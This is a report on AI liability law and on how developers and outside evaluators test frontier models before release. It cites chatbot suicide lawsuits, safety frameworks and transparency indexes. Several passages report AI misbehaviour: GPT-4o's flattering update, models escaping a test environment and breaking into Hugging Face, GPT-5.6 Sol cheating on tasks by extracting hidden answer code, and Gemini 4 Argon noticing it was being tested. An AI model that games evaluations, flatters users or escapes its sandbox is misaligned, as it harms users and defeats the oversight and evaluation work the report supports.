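American law varies by state, but someone suing for negligence has to show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Under the formula, a party is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm times the size of the loss. Suppose retraining a model to handle disordered eating costs $100,000 and would prevent a 50% chance of one $2 million injury. The expected loss is $1 million, so a developer that didn't retrain would look negligent. Real cases rarely have such clear numbers, but a published failure rate makes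 it much harder to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

In a design-defect claim, the plaintiff challenges the product itself, often by showing that a safer design was feasible. A company that supplies only a component is usually liable if the component was defective, or if the company substantially helped integrate it into a product and the integration made that product defective. The supplier of a sound component isn't normally responsible for what someone else builds with it.

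*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested how these rules apply to chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google in federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become dependent on characters in the Character.AI app, that the app's design was dangerous for children, and that the companies had failed to warn users. The app's founders had worked on language models at Google.

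In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. The component-part claim against Google survived because Garcia had alleged that Google took a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. A claim that Google had knowingly assisted Character Technologies also survived. Google denied designing or managing the app.

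At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling didn't find that the app or Google had caused Sewell's death. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, without disclosing the terms. The case shows that a claim against a model's supplier can get past an early challenge, but not that it would win at trial. Google was also alleged to be much more closely involved than a developer that sells the same paid interface to thousands of customers.

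In *Raine v. OpenAI*, Adam Raine's parents sued in a California state court on claims that include negligence, defective design and failure to warn. They allege that OpenAI cut short its safety testing of GPT-4o to release it before a Google announcement, and that it relied on tests of single prompts although dangerous conversations can last for months. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm and nobody intervened. If a court accepted the allegations about testing, a developer's choice of tests could become evidence of carelessness.

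In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms, including the rule that users under 18 need a parent's consent. It also said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. These claims and the parents' claims about testing are each side's own assertions. The case can't settle how to divide responsibility between a developer and a separate deployer, because OpenAI both trained the model and ran the product.

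Complying with the state disclosure laws is not in itself a defence to such claims. The California, New York and Illinois laws all leave duties under other laws in place. New York's also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for a catastrophic harm. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly proposed that a developer that met conditions such as publishing a safety protocol would be liable for critical harms only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly. California, by contrast, has since January 2026 barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

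### Can the developer rely on its contract?

Suppose the developer's contract requires the homework company to add "appropriate filters" and to repay the developer for any claims. The homework company installs a filter that misses new slang, and a student receives harmful advice about food. The developer knew from its own tests that the model gave harmful answers to 3% of prompts about disordered eating.

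The contract doesn't affect the developer's duties before release. Under the AI Act, the developer must evaluate a model with systemic risk whatever its customers have promised. The same is true of the release reports required in the three US states. In China, the homework company's filter wouldn't count towards the model's 90%.

In the EU, the contract also doesn't protect the developer from the family's claim. The directive prohibits companies from using a contract to limit their liability to an injured person, and a mistake by another company that contributed to the damage doesn't reduce that liability. The developer would have to argue that its component wasn't defective, or that the defect came from the design of the finished product. That argument would be fairly strong if the homework company had switched off a working safeguard, but it is weak here because the developer knew about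 the 3% and could foresee that a tutor for teenagers would receive such questions.

American law gives the contract more weight as evidence. In California, a supplier can sometimes meet its duty to warn by warning a knowledgeable business customer, if the supplier actually and reasonably relies on that customer to pass the warning on. A developer that disclosed the 3%, specified which filter tests to run and checked the results before granting access would have a good case that it acted reasonably. The words "appropriate filters" in a contract with eight people, none of whom knew about the 3%, would help it very little. A warning also doesn't necessarily defeat a claim that the model's design was defective. The student never agreed to the developer's contract, and even if she had accepted similar terms, she could probably have canceled them, because minors in California can cancel most contracts.

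The amount the developer owes may also depend on the type of claim. Suppose a California jury finds the developer 40% at fault for negligence and awards $500,000 for treatment and other financial losses and $1.5 million for suffering. The family could collect the full $500,000 from the developer but only 40% of the $1.5 million, or $1.1 million in total. In a strict product-liability claim, companies that supplied the same defective product can each owe the full $2 million.

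The promise to repay is often valid between the two companies, subject to national or state contract law. The EU directive expressly allows the maker of a finished product to give up its right to recover money from a software supplier, but only if the supplier is a small business. The filter's maker might qualify, but a large developer would have to rely on ordinary contract law.

Even a valid promise is worth little if the homework company can't pay. A developer that leaves filters to its customers therefore has a financial reason to check that the filters work and that the customers are insured.

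## How test results become a release decision

Outside China, hardly any law sets a score that a model must reach, so a developer's own staff usually decide whether its test results are good enough. They first freeze a version of the model, called a release candidate, so that everyone tests the same version. Testers run the final evaluations and compare the results with the limits in the company's safety framework. A review group reads the evidence and recommends releasing the model, restricting it or sending it back for more training. Someone with authority over the release then decides, and the company publishes a system card at launch.

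OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this stage for updates to ChatGPT. Automated tests measure the model's abilities and behaviour, and in-house experts talk to it at length, which staff call "vibe checks". Safety tests cover malicious requests and sensitive subjects such as suicide. The most capable models also go through dangerous-capability evaluations and red-teaming. Finally, before deciding whether to release the new version, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test and looks at their ratings, preferences and usage.

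In early 2025, results from OpenAI's tests with malicious requests could block a launch, but the company used its tests for invented facts and deception mostly to track progress.

### Who can stop a release

Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior employees reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, decides and can reject that recommendation, so the people who know the evidence best can't prevent a release. The board can reverse the decision, and its Safety and Security Committee oversees the process.

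The framework also covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI says its safeguards address many smaller harms too.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. It dropped that unilateral commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, relies heavily on published Risk Reports. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the February rewrite as giving the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust each a veto over big advances in capability. The Trust's members own no shares in Anthropic and choose some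 of its directors. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also let the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers.

A veto is stronger than advice because one doubter is enough to stop a release. A veto helps less if all four parties read the same report and miss the same problem. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so outsiders mostly have to trust the company.

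### Testing the version that ships

A test result describes one version of a model. If the developer keeps training after the final tests, nobody knows how much of the result still holds. Smaller changes can matter too, such as compressing the model to make it cheaper to run or editing the system prompt on the morning of the launch. To guard against this, the developer can record a cryptographic hash (a short code computed from a file) for the tested weights, system prompt and filter. Any change to a file changes its code, so matching codes at release show that the developer shipped what it tested.

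A company has to test the model that combines its changes, even if it has tested each change separately. OpenAI's staff often try out many small adjustments individually, then combine them in a single model. Suppose a company accepts a rise of up to five percentage points in how often its model agrees with a user who is wrong. Three adjustments that each add three points would all pass, but together they might add nine points, or more if they reinforce one another.

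A model may need new tests even if it hasn't changed. In its entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI gives changes in infrastructure, application code and threat conditions as reasons for new red-teaming. For example, a jailbreak that spreads online would change threat conditions and could make recent results obsolete. Repeating every test after every edit would be wasteful, so a developer could run a short set of tests after each change, and the full set after further training or whenever the short set gives a different result. The developer may have to release an urgent fix first and run the tests later the same day.

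Short testing periods make test results less reliable. Charnock and colleagues found that the time outside evaluators get before release ranges from none to more than 20 working days. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 runs, and the developer allows 500 runs a day. Testers who run tests for six days have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. Testers who have five days, and spend three of them setting up tests and repairing faulty ones, have only a 63% chance. A short period before a fixed launch date also leaves the developer little time to act on a bad result.

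### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and it completed the release the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

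The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's published rules for its models discourage it. OpenAI released the new version because of the good test results, despite the testers' unease, and later described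 this decision as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it measured, among other things, the share of thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. A model trained to please its raters will tend to get good ratings whether or not its answers are good for them. The expert testers were the closest thing OpenAI had to an independent check.

OpenAI watched how people used the update over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

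OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the launch process, planned early trials with volunteers, and said it would publish known limitations for small updates as well as large ones. These changes are sensible, but they don't specify how many testers must have concerns before a launch is stopped. OpenAI could require a written answer to every expert's objection before release, so that even vague worries are at least investigated.

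### The restriction on Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme to help them secure their software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

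The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that month in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear practical gain in finding them. Anthropic therefore had good grounds for caution, even if the model's advantage was narrower than it first appeared.

Anthropic's decision was easier than OpenAI's in some ways. Developers already measure hacking ability, and it could cause the kind of harm that safety frameworks cover. Anthropic could also keep working with chosen customers, so it gave up less by holding the model back than it would have by cancelling it. OpenAI was dealing with a more diffuse harm, had no test for it, and saw signs that users were happy. Developers will probably find it easier to restrict a model with dangerous hacking ability than a chatbot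 that people enjoy too much.

### What outside testers can see and publish

In both cases, the company that stood to gain from a release also judged the evidence. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for rigorous third-party assessment instead. Outsiders can try methods that the developer's staff haven't, and they have no product to launch. Governments and customers also have more reason to believe results that the developer didn't produce.

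How much outsiders can find depends on their access. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels:

| Level | What testers get | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | They send requests and read the answers, with minimal information about the model | A minor update, or a model with low risk |
| AL2 | They also see some internal data, such as the probability of each word, and substantial information | A significant jump in capability |
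| AL3 | They can examine the model's inner workings, train it further and see comprehensive information | A very large jump, or a release that depends on the result |

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving some testers early versions of models, the models' written reasoning, and versions with fewer safeguards. For its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI asked outside experts to review its malicious fine-tuning experiment rather than repeat it, because few organisations have the necessary equipment and skills. OpenAI changed the experiment in response to their comments. This was a reasonable compromise, though reviewers may miss a fault that would be obvious to someone running the experiment.

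OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline the offer. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies give it access and free usage. Assessors who refuse money still face some pressure, because the developer decides whom to invite next time.

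Secrecy is a more serious problem. OpenAI's assessors sign non-disclosure agreements. According to excerpts, these agreements treat anything an assessor learns from an unreleased model as confidential and require OpenAI's written approval before publication. OpenAI says it reviews drafts to protect confidential information and check facts.

METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June with an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned the public not to treat its evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

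A developer with the right to block outside reports can mislead readers even if it rarely uses that right. Suppose outsiders complete ten assessments and three are unfavourable. If the developer blocks two of those three, the public sees eight reports, one of them unfavourable, and the share of unfavourable results falls from 30% to 12.5%. Even if all eight reports are honest, readers can't tell whether any are missing. In a September letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of incidents in which its agents evaded safeguards.

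Announcing each assessment before it starts would make a missing report easy to notice. Testers can also disclose what a developer removed from a report. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that no redactions had mattered to its conclusions except where noted.

### Evaluators inside the company

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work inside the company, usually in its offices, with access to its staff, systems and documents. This is meant to find what tests of a finished model miss. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that regulators already inspect banks, nuclear plants and meat producers on site.

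METR carried out the first such assessment of a leading AI developer in March 2026. One employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The investigators couldn't query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

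In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the participants.

The terms fall short of Altman's promise. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. It can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce accepts no payment and controls what its report says, though OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may include the models OpenAI releases next.

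Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which six people worked at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, under which OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. These terms give Apollo considerably more freedom than a contract requiring OpenAI to approve the whole report.

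NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that critics find the programme still too narrow. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

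None of these evaluators can stop a release. Their closest route to doing so is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings and hear disputes about access. The committee is part of the board, which can reverse a release decision, so a serious warning would at least reach people who can act on it.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues want such assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every three months and, eventually, a way to take serious unresolved concerns to a government body. They acknowledge that on-site evaluators may see trade secrets, that the findings could create legal trouble for the company, and that the work takes staff time. They suggest vetting and supervising evaluators, and making them wait before joining a competitor. These measures seem workable, since inspectors in other industries also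 handle secrets.

OpenAI's pilots mainly examine whether models act against their developers' wishes during training and internal use. They may prevent another break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but a company offering homework help won't learn from them how a model answers a girl who is skipping meals.

### Voluntary tests and pledges

The US government's tests are narrower still. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a framework to measure whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks before their public release. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported in August that the White House had finished the framework on time. Developers can decline to take part, which the UK institute's experience suggests is a weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI stopped submitting some new models to the institute within months of working closely with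 it.

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on what he called self-policing. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that each company would have internal controls, an external auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

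In December they agreed on dates. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each will hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its technical controls by 31 January 2027. No date requires the auditors to finish anything. Each company also sets the standards that its controls must meet, so a favourable audit could mean only that the company had asked little of itself. (Illinois will require audits by law from 2028.)

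Common standards would help here. OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains that OpenAI wants them to examine safety claims, which are specific assertions that evidence can test. For example, assessors can test the claim "This filter blocks 95% of these requests", but "our model is safe" is too vague to check. The principles also give developers time to fix problems before publication. That makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could use, provided the final report still records what the testers originally found.

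On the testers' side, the AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including sufficient technical access. Transluce will use AEF-1 to report the conditions it worked under. But the Forum can't make developers accept the standard's conditions. An industry standards body could bind its members to them, though its board would need independent voting members to keep developers from writing the rules for their own inspections.

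### Immature methods

Even an independent tester with good access may get an unreliable result. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, but the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. A model's time horizon is the number of hours a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

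| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The outside evaluator still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other scores that OpenAI itself had supplied.

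In October, Apollo Research had difficulty interpreting its test results for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon. The model misbehaved much less than its predecessors, but it also mentioned being tested far more often, and in one case it greeted the evaluators in its written reasoning. This made Apollo less confident in the improvement. Argon also scored close to the maximum on Apollo's tests of its ability to sabotage AI research, so those tests could no longer measure the full extent of that ability.

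Developers face the same problems in their own testing, so these problems are a poor reason to exclude outside testers. METR published all three estimates and explained why it trusted none of them. A developer that reported only the 11.3-hour estimate would have been following METR's standard method, but its readers would not have known how unreliable the estimate was.

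## How company practice compares with the proposed norms

METR published an unreliable estimate along with the reasons to doubt it. This is good practice, but few rules require developers to do it. Laws, voluntary commitments and researchers' proposals together suggest eight norms for a developer about to release a model.

| Norm | Basis in law | Other basis |
|---|---|---|
| Name the hazards tested | EU Code of Practice: four risks. China: 31 risks | Seoul commitments |
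| Say how uncertain the results are | EU Code: results that other testers could reproduce | Mainly researchers |
| Test capability without safeguards | EU Code: state-of-the-art elicitation | NIST's draft guidance, Bowen and colleagues |
| Test the safeguards | EU AI Act: adversarial testing. China: refusal rates | NIST's draft guidance, Bowen and colleagues |
| Test the version that ships | China: a new assessment after important updates. US states: a new report for a substantially modified model | Mainly researchers |
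| Give outsiders access | EU Code, with two exceptions. Illinois: yearly audits from 2028 | Seoul commitments: explain what part outsiders played |
| Publish results at release | California now, New York and Illinois from January 2027 | Seoul commitments, with exceptions for sensitive details |
| Tell deployers the model's limits | EU AI Act | Partnership on AI, CDT and Data & Society |

NIST, the US standards agency, drafted guidance on the misuse of powerful models in 2024 and revised it in January 2025. The draft, which is voluntary, advises developers to estimate what a model could help attackers do and to check before release that their safeguards are strong enough.

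The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised to assess severe risks before release, set limits in advance, and hold back any model whose risks they couldn't keep within those limits. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would do this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that twelve companies had published one and six, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), had not.

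### Nine developers in June 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison of company practices. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, collected published documents on nine companies and sent each a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

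The table lists the index's entries on pre-release testing as of 3 June 2026. The five severe risks are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, deception or other misaligned behaviour, and manipulation.

| Company and model | Severe risks tested | Capability tested without refusals | Tested version released | Outside testers before release | Risk-assessment grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
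| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | All 5 | Yes | Yes | UK AI Security Institute | C+ |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 4, not manipulation | Yes | Yes | Five organisations, including UK and US government institutes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | All 5 | Filters off for outside testers | No, changed after the final tests | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | C+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | 4, not manipulation | Yes | Yes | Eight organisations, including Apollo Research | D+ |
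| xAI, Grok 4.1 | 4, not AI research | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | D- |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No details | Not stated | Yes | None | F |
| DeepSeek, V4 | None reported | Not stated | Not stated | None reported | F |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | None reported | Not stated | Not stated | None reported | F |
| Mistral, Large 3 | None reported | Not stated | Not stated | None reported | F |

On the experts' scale, a C means partial assessments with uneven methods and little outside input, so even the leading companies still need to improve considerably.

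Counting the risks each company tested overstates how thoroughly xAI tested them. For cybersecurity, xAI reported results on two public benchmarks. OpenAI used hacking exercises, known software flaws and 15 simulated networks, with 16 attempts at each, and outside testers ran additional tests. One of the experts saw "gaping holes" in xAI's assessment.

Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety tests, though it described the changes. That is better than saying nothing, but readers still have to judge whether the changes could have affected the results. Z.ai told the institute that it had released the version it tested, but it published no details of those tests, so its answer provides little assurance.

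None of the nine companies reported a new controlled uplift trial for its flagship model. Anthropic had run trials with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's system cards had not mentioned one since GPT-5. Google came closest, with an experiment on whether Gemini could change people's beliefs. In the strongest result, the odds that someone's belief changed were 3.6 times as high with the model as in a comparison group without AI. If 20% of the comparison group changed their minds, about 47% would have done so with the model. Google judged the result to be below its alert threshold.

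No company reported hiring outsiders to check its own evaluations. The outside testers in the table ran their own tests, which are useful but don't show whether the company did its tests properly. The timing of outside testing also matters. OpenAI said outside testing of GPT-5.5 finished only after broad use inside the company, while Meta said outsiders finished testing Muse Spark before such use began.

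Several developers also test their safeguards by paying people to defeat them. Anthropic offered up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to answer all five of OpenAI's biology questions. xAI's programme paid only for ordinary security flaws and excluded the model's behaviour. The institute found no public programme at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral.

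The index has no indicator for two of the eight norms: reporting uncertainty and telling deployers about limits. Uncertainty matters for some of the results the index cites. In one biology test, OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with 12 experts and used the experts' 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as a baseline. With so few experts, that score depends on one or two of them, and a different 12 might have produced a noticeably different baseline.

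For the homework company, the grades for current harms are more relevant. They are based on public safety benchmarks, including AIR-Bench, and on incidents such as lawsuits over suicides. Alibaba got a C- and Meta a D-, although Meta ranked above Alibaba on risk assessment. A company that reports nothing about biological weapons may still have a model that handles everyday requests fairly well. One of the experts cautioned that even these grades are "not a fully representative assessment of current harm".

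### What has changed since June

Newer models have made at least four of the table's rows out of date. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit a new model to the UK institute, the only outside tester listed in Anthropic's row. Anthropic's November research exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2 wasn't a controlled uplift trial, because it relied on graders' estimates instead of a comparison group.

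OpenAI also kept a new model from the UK institute in September, but in November it named four organisations for its first embedded assessments. By then it had concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Apollo Research tested Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October but had trouble interpreting the results.

Mistral's row has changed the most. In October, Mistral published a refusal rate for Mistral Large 4 that covers only malicious cyber requests, and it gave vetted partners a version with reduced moderation before releasing the weights. The rows for Meta, xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba describe the companies' practices in June and may no longer be accurate.

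### What silence can mean

The risk-assessment grades depend on what companies choose to disclose. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify the companies' claims and struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

When a developer publishes no test results, how likely it is to have run tests anyway depends on how often developers that test publish their results. Suppose half of all developers test for dangerous capabilities and 80% of those publish the results. Then about one in six of the developers that publish nothing has run tests. If only 30% of those that test publish their results, the figure rises to about two in five. The lower publication rate may be closer to the truth in China and the EU, where developers report some of their results privately to regulators.

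A deployer still can't use results that a company doesn't share, so an F in the table is a fair grade for disclosure, even if it may be unfair to the company's testers.

The index is also inconsistent about Meta's bug bounty, which covers catastrophic risks according to the summary but only privacy and security according to the detailed entry. Another weakness is an indicator for endorsing a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Someone could reasonably oppose that ban and still run excellent tests. The indicator counts towards the information-sharing and overall grades, so the risk-assessment grades are a better guide to testing.

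### Scoring openness

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items a developer could disclose, such as its data sources, computing power, safety tests and usage policies. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

The fall is hard to interpret because the researchers changed many of the items and assessed Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The three new companies don't account for all of it, because Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, which the researchers scored in both years, lost an average of 15.5 points. Every company submitted its own report in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, which lost 5 points, and Mistral,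 which lost 37. Some of the fall may therefore reflect companies' reluctance to fill in a long questionnaire, which is a kind of secrecy but not the same as withdrawing information. Some companies did stop disclosing information, however. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the computing power used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not.

Companies usually reported a wide range of evaluations, but often with too little detail for others to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't rule out that a model was trained on the answers.

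A high score shows that a company is open, not that its model is safe. A developer could earn points by publishing terrible test results in full. It could also lose points for not disclosing its energy use, which has no bearing on whether a chatbot gives a teenager harmful advice.

### Scoring promises

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, rated the twelve published safety frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Each framework's overall score is the average of its scores in four equally weighted areas.

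| Company | Finding risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

These ratings date from 2025. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which it has since rewritten, dropping its unilateral commitment to pause.

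The most worrying gap is in identifying new kinds of risk. No company scored above 10% for its process for doing this, and most safety benchmarks are weak in the same area. Every company also scored below 25% for stating how much risk it would accept. A developer that promises to avoid "severe" harm, without saying what likelihood or scale of harm it means, can approve almost any release.

SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check whether the scoring was too generous.

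A company's practice can be better or worse than its framework, and xAI's has been both. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists seven companies whose policies cover elicitation, and xAI isn't among them. Yet xAI tested Grok 4.1's dangerous capabilities with its safeguards removed. But it released Grok 4 without a model card after promising in its framework to share evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues also report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability limits, which Grok 4 exceeded on cybersecurity tests. The final version, published a month after Grok 4's release, left those limits out.

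### Whether anyone checks

California's SB 53 turns some of these promises into legal duties. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes the thinking behind the law. Companies know the most about their models, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, but it gives public bodies powers to verify what they say. The report finds the verification side unfinished, since California still has to settle how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort through incident reports, and it needs more people who can evaluate models. One author has since joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI, although both did their work on the report beforehand.

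The advocacy group ARI argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

A dispute over OpenAI's recent models fits that prediction. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported in September that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. This is a campaign group's allegation, not a ruling. A missing document is also the easiest kind of breach for outsiders to notice. They would find it much harder to discover that a published assessment relied on five days of careless testing.

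The case also shows how ratings and laws can give companies conflicting incentives. SaferAI gives higher ratings for precise promises, while SB 53 gives companies a reason to keep them vague. A required minimum set of assessments would remove the advantage of promising less.

### Cost

Cost is a good explanation for some of the gaps between company practice and the proposed norms. No developer could repeat a laboratory trial as long and expensive as Active Site's for every model, and a small company might struggle to pay for expert testers.

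Several of the norms take little effort to follow. A developer already knows whether it changed the model after the final tests, and it can publish that in one sentence. Confidence intervals take minutes to calculate. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a framework matching the best of the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Each measure in that combination was acceptable to at least one company, though this doesn't prove that one company could manage them all at once.

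### Competition

Suppose a month of extra testing costs a developer $20 million and saves it an expected $50 million in lawsuits and lost customers, for an expected net gain of $30 million. If a rival skips the tests, launches first and takes $200 million in sales from the developer, the developer ends up $170 million worse off. Both companies would gain if both tested, but neither wants to be the first to commit to testing.

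According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI say they support having the option to slow down or pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the US and China, stop at the same time and can verify that the others have. The experts wanted unilateral commitments instead. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, complained in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

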